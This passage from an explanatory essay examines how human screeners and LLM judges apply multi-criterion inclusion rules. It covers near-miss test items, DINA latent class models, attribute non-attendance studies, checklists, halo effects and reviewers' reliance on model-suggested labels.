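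To test one screener, a project therefore needs about 70 near-misses. If a tenth of the papers she screens are near-misses, she has to screen 700. A crowd worker who judges seven texts will never see enough near-misses, so the project has to pool many workers' answers and, as with response times, learns only about the group. The pooled judgements should also cover many different papers, because 35 judgements of one paper with a well-hidden country mostly measure how hard that country is to find.

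The datasets that Ramírez and colleagues released may already be large enough for this test. If the unacceptable texts split evenly, each dataset contains about 60 judgements of each kind from the workers who answered the whole question.

### Why ordinary control items miss it

Control items often have obvious answers, and a paper that obviously doesn't belong tends to fail several criteria. As a control item, a study of Portuguese schoolchildren catches a screener who isn't reading at all, but not one who checks only age, because that screener rejects it correctly.

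The problem grows with the number of criteria. Suppose a rule requires items to pass five independent criteria, and half of all items pass each one. A rater who skips the fifth criterion is exposed only by items that fail it and pass the other four. These make up 1 in 32 of all items, or 1 in 31 of those that should be rejected. A random sample of 30 items that should be rejected has a 37 per cent chance of including none that would expose her. With two criteria, a skipped one is more likely to be exposed, but a worker who checked only the easy criterion could still expect to score about 77 per cent on the control items used by Ramírez and colleagues, who required 76 per cent.

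### Making near-miss items

When natural near-misses are rare, a project can alter an item that meets every criterion so that it fails one. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) describes such a test of MARC, an AI judge that scores answers to questions about meetings. GPT-5.2 inserted exactly one factual error into each correct answer and cited the passage in the meeting's transcript that contradicted the error. MARC then scored the altered answers.

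| Inserted error | Answers | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the wrong order or at the wrong time | 12 | 100% |
| Statement given to the wrong speaker | 95 | 98% |
| Claim reversed | 58 | 95% |
| Invented detail | 18 | 83% |
| Number changed | 56 | 79% |

MARC caught 92 per cent of the errors overall, but it was much weaker on numbers than on speakers. Its highest rate, 100 per cent, is uncertain because it comes from only 12 errors. A judge that misses a fifth of such errors would still catch all 12 about 7 per cent of the time.

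The gaps were wider in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), which tested an earlier generation of AI evaluators. In one test, an evaluator chose the original answer over a less coherent version in 82 of 91 cases, but over a version with grammatical mistakes in only 8 of 92. Its verdicts were inconsistent in 60 of those 92 cases. These results don't show that the evaluator overlooked the grammar, because it was comparing two answers rather than applying an AND rule, and it may have detected the mistakes but treated them as too small to matter.

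Someone has to check machine-made near-misses. For *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, human annotators examined 59 errors inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 59 by GPT-5, and judged 90 per cent of Gemini's and 97 per cent of GPT-5's to be real. If a tenth of the supposed near-misses actually meet the rule, a careful rater who is wrong 5 per cent of the time will appear to have a false-accept rate of 14 per cent, because her correct acceptances within that tenth will be counted as errors.

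Edits can also leave traces of the original text. If someone changes a trial's stated location from Kenya to Portugal but doesn't remove the acknowledgment of a hospital in Nairobi, a careful screener has a reason to say yes.

### Did she skip the country or get it wrong?

A second group of raters can help show whether people who accept country near-misses skipped the country criterion or misjudged it. This group sees the same papers but answers only the question "Are the participants living in Africa?"

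Suppose the second group wrongly says yes to 10 per cent of the near-misses, while the group with the whole question wrongly accepts 40 per cent. If the papers themselves were the problem, both groups should struggle with them. To estimate how often the first group skipped the country, assume that everyone judges age correctly, that those who check the country are wrong 10 per cent of the time, and that those who skip it always accept. Write w for the error rate on the whole question, e for the rate on the part question and s for the share of judgements in which raters skipped the country:

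w = s + (1 − s) × e

s = (w − e) / (1 − e) = (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.33

So raters skipped the country about a third of the time, though this estimate is rough. With 35 judgements in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 14 to 53 per cent, and with 200 in each group it still runs from 25 to 41 per cent.

A third of raters might instead be saying yes without reading anything. Or people might check the country but get it wrong 40 per cent of the time because the whole question is so tiring. Either would produce the same 40 per cent acceptance rate on country near-misses, but the rates on the other papers would differ. The table shows the percentage of each kind of paper that the group would accept.

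| What the raters do | Meets both | Fails only on country | Fails only on age | Fails both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always check both | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Skip the country a third of the time | 93 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Misjudge the country 40% of the time, in either direction | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Say yes without reading a third of the time | 93 | 40 | 33 | 33 |

A project can use papers that fail both criteria to identify raters who don't read. It can use papers that meet both to identify raters who confuse countries, because they wrongly reject many of these papers, while raters who skip the country criterion never reject a paper because of its country. A project that plants only near-misses would lose this information.

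The labels can't distinguish a skipped check from a lenient one, because a rater who looks for the country but accepts weak evidence, such as an African co-author, could produce exactly the same numbers as one who sometimes doesn't look. The lenient rater might accept weaker evidence on the whole question than on the part question because a clear pass on age has already made the paper seem relevant, which would be a halo effect.

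The comparison also assumes that the two groups are equally careful. Hosking and colleagues had one group score answers overall and another mark errors, and barred people from doing both so that practice at one task couldn't influence the other. They paid 30 pence per pair of answers for overall scores and 60 pence for marking errors, since the second task takes longer. People who choose a longer, better-paid task may differ from those who choose a quick one. Assigning raters at random after they sign up avoids this problem, as long as one group doesn't drop out more than the other.

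Hosking and colleagues also asked the people who marked errors to give an overall quality score at the end. A screening project could likewise have some raters answer a question about each criterion before giving their own verdict. If false accepts fall from 40 to 10 per cent in that group, the raters were able to apply the rule once the questions made them check the country.

### A model with a hidden list of criteria

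Comparing error rates uses only some of the labels. A statistical model can use all of them, including those on papers that meet the rule or fail it in several ways. In this model, each rater has a hidden list of the criteria she checks. She labels a paper yes if it meets every criterion on her list and no otherwise, apart from occasional accidental errors.

For a rater with list a, let h = 1 if the item meets everything on the list and h = 0 if it doesn't. Two error rates describe the accidents:

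P(yes) = 1 − r if h = 1

P(yes) = f if h = 0

Nobody observes the list, so the likelihood of a rater's labels adds up every list she might have, weighted by the share π(a) of raters who have it:

L = Σₐ π(a) × Πⱼ P(label on item j, given a)

With two criteria there are four possible lists: both, age only, country only, and neither. Multiplying L across raters gives the likelihood of the whole dataset. A computer then searches for the values of π, r and f that make the observed labels most probable.

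The model also gives the probability that a particular rater ignores a criterion. Suppose a quarter of raters ignore the country and the rest check both criteria, and that both accident rates are 10 per cent. A rater accepts three of the four papers she sees that fail only on country. If she checks the country, the probability of that pattern is 0.1³ × 0.9, or 0.0009. If she ignores it, the probability is 0.9³ × 0.1, or 0.0729, which is 81 times as large. Since three times as many raters check the country as ignore it, the odds that she ignores it are 81 to 3, a probability of 96 per cent. Four papers are enough to reach such a high probability only because the model assumes that she either always checks the country or never does.

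Researchers in educational testing call this the DINA model (short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate"). In it, a student has a hidden set of skills and answers a question correctly if she has every skill it requires, apart from slips and lucky guesses. Here the students are raters and the questions are papers. Having skill k corresponds to skipping criterion k, requiring skill k corresponds to failing criterion k, and answering correctly corresponds to saying yes. A rater accepts the Portuguese paper if she has the one "skill" it requires, ignoring the country.

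The counterpart for an OR rule is DINO, which *Using JAGS for Bayesian Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling* (2017) describes alongside DINA. In DINO, a person succeeds if she has at least one of the relevant skills. The translation to judging by criteria is more natural here, because the skill is attending to a criterion. She says yes if the item meets at least one criterion she attends to.

### When no amount of data helps

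When every paper in a batch meets both criteria or fails both, people who check one criterion give the same labels as people who check both, apart from accidental errors. The likelihood then depends only on the two groups' combined share of raters. However many such papers are labelled, 60 per cent of raters checking both and none checking only age fits exactly as well as none checking both and 60 per cent checking only age.

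Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, worked out what a test must contain for DINA to have a single best answer. Translated to screening, their conditions are:

- for each criterion, at least one item that fails only that one
- for each criterion, at least three items that fail it
- after setting aside one near-miss per criterion, no two criteria with the same pattern of passes and failures across the remaining items

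The last condition is easy to overlook. Gu and Xu simulated a test of ten items with two criteria. In screening terms, one item failed only the first criterion, one failed only the second, and eight failed both. Even with 100,000 simulated people, very different estimates fitted the data equally well. In one, the rate of accidental yeses was 20 per cent for each item that failed a single criterion. In another, it was 32 per cent for the item that failed only the first criterion and 5 per cent for the item that failed only the second. Someone who saw only the second pair of estimates could conclude that people found one criterion much harder than the other, even though the simulation treated the two alike.

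These conditions apply when every item has its own accident rates. A project that measures those rates separately, for instance with part questions, might need less, but it would still need near-misses. It also has to know which criteria each item actually meets, which usually means paying experts to judge the criteria one by one.

### Attributes that shoppers and patients ignore

Economists have for years studied attribute non-attendance with latent class models, which sort people into unobserved groups by which attributes they ignore. With four attributes there are 16 possible groups, and with six there are 64.

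Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Attribute nonattendance in COVID‐19 vaccine choice*, asked 1,576 Chinese adults to choose between hypothetical vaccines that differed in effectiveness, length of protection, side effects and price. Each person made four choices and could decline both vaccines. A simple latent class model estimated that only 9.5 per cent of people attended to all four attributes and that 73 per cent ignored the price.

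Those figures are probably too pessimistic, because the simple model assumes that everyone who attends to an attribute cares about it equally. Suppose that most people who attend to price choose the cheaper option 88 per cent of the time, but someone who cares only a little about price chooses it 57 per cent of the time. If she ignored price, she would choose it 50 per cent of the time. The model allows only full weight or none, and since 57 is much closer to 50 than to 88, it will usually classify her as ignoring price.

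Xiao and colleagues also fitted a model with several groups whose tastes differed. It matched the data better and raised the estimated share of people who attended to everything to 29 per cent. The estimated share who ignored the length of protection fell from 43 to 7 per cent, but 64 per cent still appeared to ignore the price. The model also made at least one unconvincing prediction, that extending protection from one year to three would cut the chance of vaccination by 99 per cent in a group that made up about 5 per cent of the sample.

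The correction was more drastic in *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* (Arora, Quaife and colleagues, 2022). Health workers made seven choices between two jobs, with the option of keeping their current one. The table shows the estimated share of 202 community health workers who ignored each job attribute.

| Attribute | Simple model | Model that lets tastes vary |
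|---|---|---|
| Salary | 100% | 0% |
| Workload | 83% | 68% |
| Effect on the community's health | 72% | 0% |
| Quality of the facility | 70% | 0% |
| Training | 48% | 0% |
| Management | 22% | 0% |

The first model implies that nobody looked at the salary, and the second implies that everybody did. The second fits the choices much better, and Arora and colleagues conclude that the first, simpler model may have misclassified weak preferences as non-attendance.

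The zeros mean that differences in taste are enough to explain the choices, but they don't prove that everyone read every line. They also have no margins of error, because when first estimates suggested that people always attended to an attribute, the researchers removed the possibility of ignoring it and fitted the model again. The 68 per cent for workload is very uncertain too, with a standard error that allows anything from about 23 to 94 per cent.

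Workers also seemed to prefer a salary 20 per cent below average to an average one, which neither model explains. Arora and colleagues suspect that some of them read quickly, saw "20%" and took it for a raise, which would mean they attended to the salary but misread it.

Non-attendance can remain even when a model lets tastes vary. *Inferring Attribute Non-Attendance Using Eye Tracking in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Yegoryan, Guhl and Klapper, 2018) allowed for both varying tastes and non-attendance in two marketing studies, and found that most people used only three or four of six attributes and almost nobody used all six.

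A screener's own priorities have less influence, because the rule requires both criteria however little she cares about the country. But in AI preference comparisons, a labeller who checks the facts but gives them little weight makes much the same choices as one who checks them only occasionally. Confusing the two matters a great deal, because the first needs clearer instructions, while the second may need more time.

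### People who skip a criterion only sometimes

All these models are simplest when a person ignores the same attribute throughout. *Stated or inferred attribute non-attendance?* (Mariel, Hoyos and Meyerhoff, 2013) tested what happens when people don't do this, using simulated people whose habits were known. It used a related method, which infers that someone ignored an attribute if their estimated preference for it is small and uncertain.

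When people ignored an attribute in all their choices or in none, the method was right about 90 to 95 per cent of the time. When ignoring varied from choice to choice, it was right at most about 80 per cent of the time. In the simulation where people ignored the attribute in 20 per cent of choices, simply guessing that nobody ever ignored it would also have been right 80 per cent of the time.

Even the higher figures depend on choosing a good cutoff, and the best cutoff changed with the amount of non-attendance, which is what researchers want to find out. With the cutoff proposed in earlier research, the method was right only 43 per cent of the time when 60 per cent of people consistently ignored the attribute.

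Occasional skipping also distorted the estimates for attributes that everyone had considered, whereas consistent skipping affected only the estimate for the ignored attribute. Raters probably skip criteria on some papers but not others, so a model that sorts them into permanent types may fit them badly. The near-miss test avoids this problem because it estimates how often people accept near-miss papers without assuming who skips which criteria.

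### Reasons, self-reports and correlations

A project without near-misses might look for weaker signs, such as criteria that raters never mention in their written reasons. If a screener's reasons always mention age and never the country, it is worth checking whether she skips the country, but she may simply write short reasons. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) compared the explanations of four annotators who had judged how pairs of sentences relate. The annotators differed in their style of explanation as well as in the labels they chose, and the paper treats these differences as stable habits of each person. A missing mention is therefore more informative if the rater usually lists everything she checked.

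Asking raters what they ignored is easy, and Mariel and colleagues found that accurate answers would remove the bias from the estimates, even when people ignored different attributes in different choices. But accurate answers are hard to get. Yegoryan and colleagues point out that such reports depend on people's memory, their beliefs about themselves and their motivation to answer. In several of the studies that Mariel and colleagues review, models that inferred non-attendance from choices fitted better than models that relied on what people reported. Raters who fear losing their pay have a further reason to say they checked everything.

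High correlations between ratings are also ambiguous. If raters nearly always give the same answer for age and country, they may be copying one answer into the other box, or the two criteria may really go together in those papers. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, met a similar problem when annotators applied nine yes-or-no criteria to sentences from commercial documents. The criteria belonged to three categories meant to be mutually exclusive, but nearly half of the sentences that triggered any category triggered more than one. Rair and colleagues say such overlap can result from a badly designed scheme or from sentences that make several points at once.

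They also measure overlap in each direction. If 90 per cent of the items marked for criterion A are also marked for B, but only 30 per cent of those marked for B are also marked for A, then A may be a special case of B. Someone who copies her first answer into the second box would instead produce high overlap in both directions.

The correlation is much more useful when the right answers are known. Suppose the project looks only at papers from outside Africa, so that the right answer about the country is always no, and groups them by the participants' age. If raters wrongly place 10 per cent of the studies of young adults in Africa, but 40 per cent of the studies of older adults, the answer about age is probably influencing the answer about the country. The real link between the two criteria can't explain that gap, because every paper in the comparison fails on country. The studies of older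 adults might still be vaguer about where they took place, but the project can rule this out by using pairs of papers that differ only in the participants' ages.

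## Does asking about each criterion separately solve the problem?

Suppose the screener records on a form how old the participants were and then where they lived, instead of judging directly whether the paper belongs in the review. A program accepts the paper only if both answers pass. She can't submit the form with the country left blank, or record Portugal and accept the paper anyway.

The program can also do the short-circuiting for her by showing the age question first and the second question only if the paper passes. In the earlier set of 100 papers, this takes 34 seconds per paper on average, and every early stop is valid because the program stops early only when a paper fails on age.

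But the form can't ensure that she checks the country. If she used to skip it on a third of the papers, she may now click "Africa" on the same third without checking, and the false accepts remain. The records are then more misleading than before, because they contain an explicit answer for a check she never made. Crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues had a separate question about factual mistakes and still found too few in confident answers.

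One answer can also influence another. If raters are more likely to place a Portuguese study in Africa when it meets the age criterion, the program will accept more of these papers, because the location answers are wrong even though it applies the rule correctly.

### How strongly do ratings of different criteria influence each other?

The halo effect is hard to measure because good work tends to be good in several ways at once. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate the halo effect from real quality in scores for student essays. A statistical model predicted each score from the essay's quality, the rater's severity and the criterion's difficulty. If a rater scores an essay higher than predicted on both organisation and style, a shared impression may have raised both scores. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation, across criteria, between these differences from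 the predicted scores.

Two trained people scored each essay in two English collections. In an analysis that combined their scores with scores from language models, their halo correlations were 0.36 and 0.47 in one collection and 0.53 and 0.59 in the other, so training hadn't removed the effect. But the measured size of the effect depends heavily on the analysis. When Sunkavalli analysed the human scores alone, the correlations were between 0 and 0.26.

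In a clearer comparison, six of the cheaper models scored essays from Brazil's national school-leaving exam on five criteria, first in one request and then with a separate request for each criterion. The median halo correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models had a lower correlation. With separate requests, a model couldn't match one score to the others because it never saw them. It still read the whole essay each time, which may explain why some of the correlation remained.

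A project could also give each criterion to a different human rater. Ramírez and colleagues did this in their separate tasks. The combined labels were better than those from the whole question in some datasets and worse in others.

### Six physicians, two ways of judging an answer

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, tested how finely experts should divide up a judgement. Six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' medical questions, 100 each from doctors, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. They judged whether each answer was correct, whether it was relevant and whether it communicated risks. In one design they rated the whole answer on each criterion, and in the other they rated up to six of its sentences one at a time. Both designs asked about the criteria separately, so the experiment tested whether also splitting up the text helped.

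In the table, an agreement score of 1 is perfect. The table shows a range when the score depends on how the researchers combined the sentence ratings. The cost is one physician's pay at the study's rate of $25 an hour.

| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Agreement on relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Agreement on communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |
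| Average time per answer | 239 s | 460 s |
| Cost per answer | $1.66 | $3.19 |

Three physicians rated each answer, so the full cost was about $5 for rating whole answers and $9.60 for rating individual sentences. Rating three sentences instead of six gave similar results in about half the time, which removes the difference in cost.

The sentence design did badly on relevance, probably because relevance depends on context. A background sentence may look irrelevant on its own but still belong in the answer. Physicians agreed poorly about risks in both designs. A rater has to think of a warning to notice that an answer leaves it out, and highlighting a sentence doesn't help with that.

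Much of the gain in agreement on correctness could have arisen because nearly every sentence was correct. The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which doesn't adjust for one answer being much more common than the others. Two raters who each marked 97 per cent of sentences as correct at random would score about 0.91. If they marked 88 per cent of whole answers as correct in the same way, they would score 0.68. The physicians' average correctness ratings were close to 0.97 for sentences and 0.88 for whole answers.

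Physicians scored the doctors' answers 0.78 for correctness when rating them whole, but 0.99 when rating them sentence by sentence. GPT-4's score rose only from 0.92 to 0.98, and Llama's stayed at 0.93. The doctors had written the shortest answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters took length as a sign of quality. If so, this was a halo effect, and rating single sentences reduced it. However, raters may also have marked short answers down for leaving something out, which they couldn't do when rating single sentences.

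### Do checklists make raters more consistent?

Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, divided instructions for language models into yes-or-no requirements, such as whether each hotel review in a list is only one sentence long. Three experts judged five models' responses to 50 instructions, always giving each response an overall score from 1 to 5 before going through the requirements. Agreement about which of two responses was better rose from 0.28 with overall scores to 0.53 with the checklist. The experts knew the responses better by the time they reached the checklist, which may account for some of the improvement.

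Crowd workers answered the same yes-or-no questions. Even with a separate question for each requirement, the majority answer of three workers matched the experts' answer only 84 per cent of the time, falling to 81 per cent on the harder instructions.

Raters sometimes agree less on individual criteria than on the total score. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people who marked students' written work reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on only 5 of 31 criteria in economics and 32 of 72 in medicine, though they agreed better on the total score. Errors on separate criteria partly cancel out in a total, but under an AND rule one mistaken "no" is enough to reject a good item. A checklist can therefore be reliable enough for marking essays but too unreliable for deciding which papers enter a review.

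A checklist also has to contain the right criteria, because a rater who checks every item can still reach the wrong verdict if the criteria are wrong. For *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators chose between two answers in each of 100 cases, using criteria written by either people or Google's Gemini model. They struggled when Gemini's criteria were poor. In one failure from the benchmark, a model had written criteria that rewarded following the instruction literally, so an answer that broke the safety policy passed.

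Raters of medical notes agreed much more closely in *Consultation Checklists* (2022) than in an earlier study without checklists, but the two studies used different notes and different numbers of raters. Higher agreement also doesn't necessarily mean better checking. A trial with near-miss items would test the checking more directly.

### Judging an argument by its weakest step

In 2020, Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, tried checking the steps of an argument separately. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote true or false claims about them. They supported each claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations that counted against it. Judges who hadn't read the review saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

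The experiment covered 49 claims, with about four steps each. At the setting that best avoided false accepts, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Under this strict setting, which Ought chose after seeing the results, a claim failed if roughly the lowest estimate for any step was below 23 per cent. A more moderate setting lowered precision from about 0.9 to 0.6 and raised recall only from about 0.4 to 0.5.

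Low recall is to be expected when honest errors accumulate across several steps. Recall was also low because some experts had chosen poor quotations and some reviewers implied their point without stating it.

Nine false claims passed under the moderate setting, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that he was glad about the politics. He actually admired the film's artistic treatment of history. Each judge had only one question to answer, but seems to have accepted evidence just because it was on the right subject. A screener asked only about country could make the same mistake by accepting a paper because it cites African studies.

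### Reminders, delays and other small changes

A reminder is the easiest measure. In *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics, preferences*, Kassie, Zeleke and colleagues (2022) asked 960 farming households in Ethiopia to choose between livestock markets with different fees and facilities, such as water troughs and a veterinary clinic. Halfway through the 12 choices, the interviewer mentioned that some earlier respondents hadn't paid attention to all the services, and asked people to consider every one.

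The estimated share of people who considered everything rose from 6 to 18 per cent after the reminder in one statistical model, but fell from 0.61 to 0.45 per cent in another. The researchers emphasise the rise, but the model behind it sorted people into different groups before and after the reminder, so its two figures aren't strictly comparable. Every household received the reminder, so practice could also explain a change. Both models can also misclassify weak preferences as non-attendance, as can the simple models of vaccine and job choices.

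In *The Effect of Thinking Time on Attribute Non-Attendance in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Mandeville, Cooper and colleagues (2016) tracked the eyes of 43 people as they made 25 choices between doctors' appointments. People were randomly assigned either to work at their own pace or to wait at least 25 seconds before moving on. Those who had to wait looked at significantly more of the attributes. Appointment length influenced their choices but not those of the self-paced group, which suggests that they used some of the extra information. The study was small, and the conference abstract reporting it doesn't give the size of the increase.

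A delay on every paper would also slow down valid short-circuits. In the set of 100 papers, 40 fail on age after 10 seconds each, so a 25-second minimum would waste a total of 10 minutes. The form could impose the delay only before a "yes", but then "no" would become the quicker answer.

People do respond to such differences in effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed suggested readings of emissions figures from company reports. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged an error were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect.

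The same problem arises if a project demands evidence for only one answer. A screener who must quote the paper when she says yes can avoid that work by saying no. It would be fairer to have her copy the sentence that names the country whichever answer she gives. She would have to find the sentence to copy it, and a program could confirm that it appears in the paper. To limit the work, the project could require this only for the hardest criterion, and only for papers that have passed the others. None of these trials tested this design, so a project should try it on near-miss papers first.

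Giving each rater the criteria in a random order can help when several people label each paper. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters check only the first criterion on the form, and the rest make no mistakes. If age always comes first, a majority of three raters will accept 65 per cent of the papers that fail only on country, or 13 of the 20 in the set. With random order, only 30 per cent of raters will wrongly accept any given near-miss (a paper that fails on just one criterion). Some will now accept papers that fail only on age, but the majority accepts about 9 of the 40 near-misses, compared with 13 before. Random order doesn't reduce the average number of mistakes a single rater makes, and it doesn't stop raters from looking for the easiest criterion wherever it appears.

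### Can a language model check the criteria instead?

A program can send each criterion to a language model in a separate request, which guarantees that the model processes every question. Models also show halo effects, which *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes as a tendency to give similar scores on different criteria even when an answer is clearly weaker on some. Scoring each criterion independently reduced this tendency but cost more. Later requests shouldn't include earlier scores, because *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that a model's judgement is no longer independent once it sees previous scores.

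Reducing the halo effect doesn't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three language models on about 5,000 human-labelled judgements. The models judged one criterion at a time and, in another run, read the whole list at once. The study's main conclusions were the same either way. When judging one criterion at a time, the models matched the human verdict on 76 to 79 per cent of yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and 70 to 80 per cent for chatbots' health advice.

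A second model protects against errors less than a second independent rater would. The study also included Jev, a specialised model that returns only probabilities. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote among such models would mostly give the same wrong answer in these cases.

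Results from health questions are mixed. In *RubricsTree* (2026), an automated evaluator with yes-or-no criteria agreed with six experts much more closely than one that gave overall scores (kappa of 0.79 against 0.43). These were two complete systems with different criteria, so asking separate questions may not explain the whole difference. When Bologna and colleagues gave GPT-4o their instructions, judging sentence by sentence brought its judgments closer to the physicians' on correctness by one measure, but further from them on relevance.

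The wording of each question also matters. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that choices such as prompt wording and model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They warn that when a criterion is vague, a model may judge surface features such as fluency instead. A model could do this as easily when asked separately about "quality" as when asked about all the criteria at once.

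### Do people keep checking once they see a suggestion?

Many projects have a model propose labels and a person review them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 crowd workers, who labelled themes in conversations about health and local politics. Without suggestions, the majority of five workers chose 40 per cent of the labels GPT-4 had given. When workers saw GPT-4's labels, this rose to between 81 and 87 per cent.

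Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions took longer, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 for those without help, though they also had to rate how useful the suggestions were. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others, so there was no clear sign that they had stopped reading. Some suggestions may have helped them notice themes they would otherwise have missed. Because the task was subjective, we can't tell from the study which labels were right.

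Labels from workers who have seen a model's suggestions are a poor test of that model. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Agreement also became misleading, since all five workers agreed with 8 per cent of GPT-4's labels when working alone but with 38 per cent when the form had already highlighted them.

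In the experiment on emissions figures, where the questions had right answers, Beck and colleagues found that people sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who viewed it favourably. A project could plant some wrong suggestions to see which reviewers still check them.

Dietz's *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a prototype in which experts first mark the information that a good answer must contain. A model may tidy up their wording but can't add criteria of its own. It then looks for that information in large numbers of answers. This order prevents people from simply approving a model's proposal, though the model can still make mistakes in the matching. Dietz doesn't report a trial of the design.

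The equivalent in a screening project would be for the screener to record the country before she sees the model's answer. The program could then prompt her to recheck only the papers where the two answers differ. This would catch some careless answers without suggesting an answer to her first, but it would miss papers where she and the model gave the same wrong answer.

### When to ask the whole question, the parts or both

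| Situation | What to ask | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The criteria are factual and the rule is fixed | The parts, combined by a program | The program applies the rule exactly and records which criterion failed |
| One check rejects many items quickly | The parts in order, until the verdict is settled | It saves time, and every early stop is valid |
| A criterion depends on context or on something missing | That criterion, about the whole item | Smaller pieces hide the context |
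| The written rule may not match what people mean by it | Both, with different raters | Differences show where the rule needs changing |
| Criteria trade off against each other | The overall choice, plus a rating for each part | No fixed rule can combine the parts |
| Raters may be skipping a criterion | Both, on near-miss items | The whole question shows whether they check without prompting |

When the same person answers questions about each criterion and a question about the overall verdict, the best order depends on the purpose. The criterion questions should come first if the goal is the best possible verdict, because they may prompt checks the rater would have skipped. To learn how the rater judges without help, researchers have to ask for the overall verdict first, as Qin and colleagues did in their study.

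Asking both the part questions and the whole question about every item is slow and seldom necessary. A project with 1,000 papers could ask the part questions in order, which would take about nine and a half hours at 34 seconds per paper. The answers would show which papers probably fail only on country. To find some that fail only on age, the project would also have to check the country of a sample of the papers rejected early. Detecting a large difference in false accepts takes 35 near-misses of each kind. An expert could confirm these 70 papers, and other raters could then answer the whole question about them. Labelling each paper once, at 50 seconds per paper, would take another hour.
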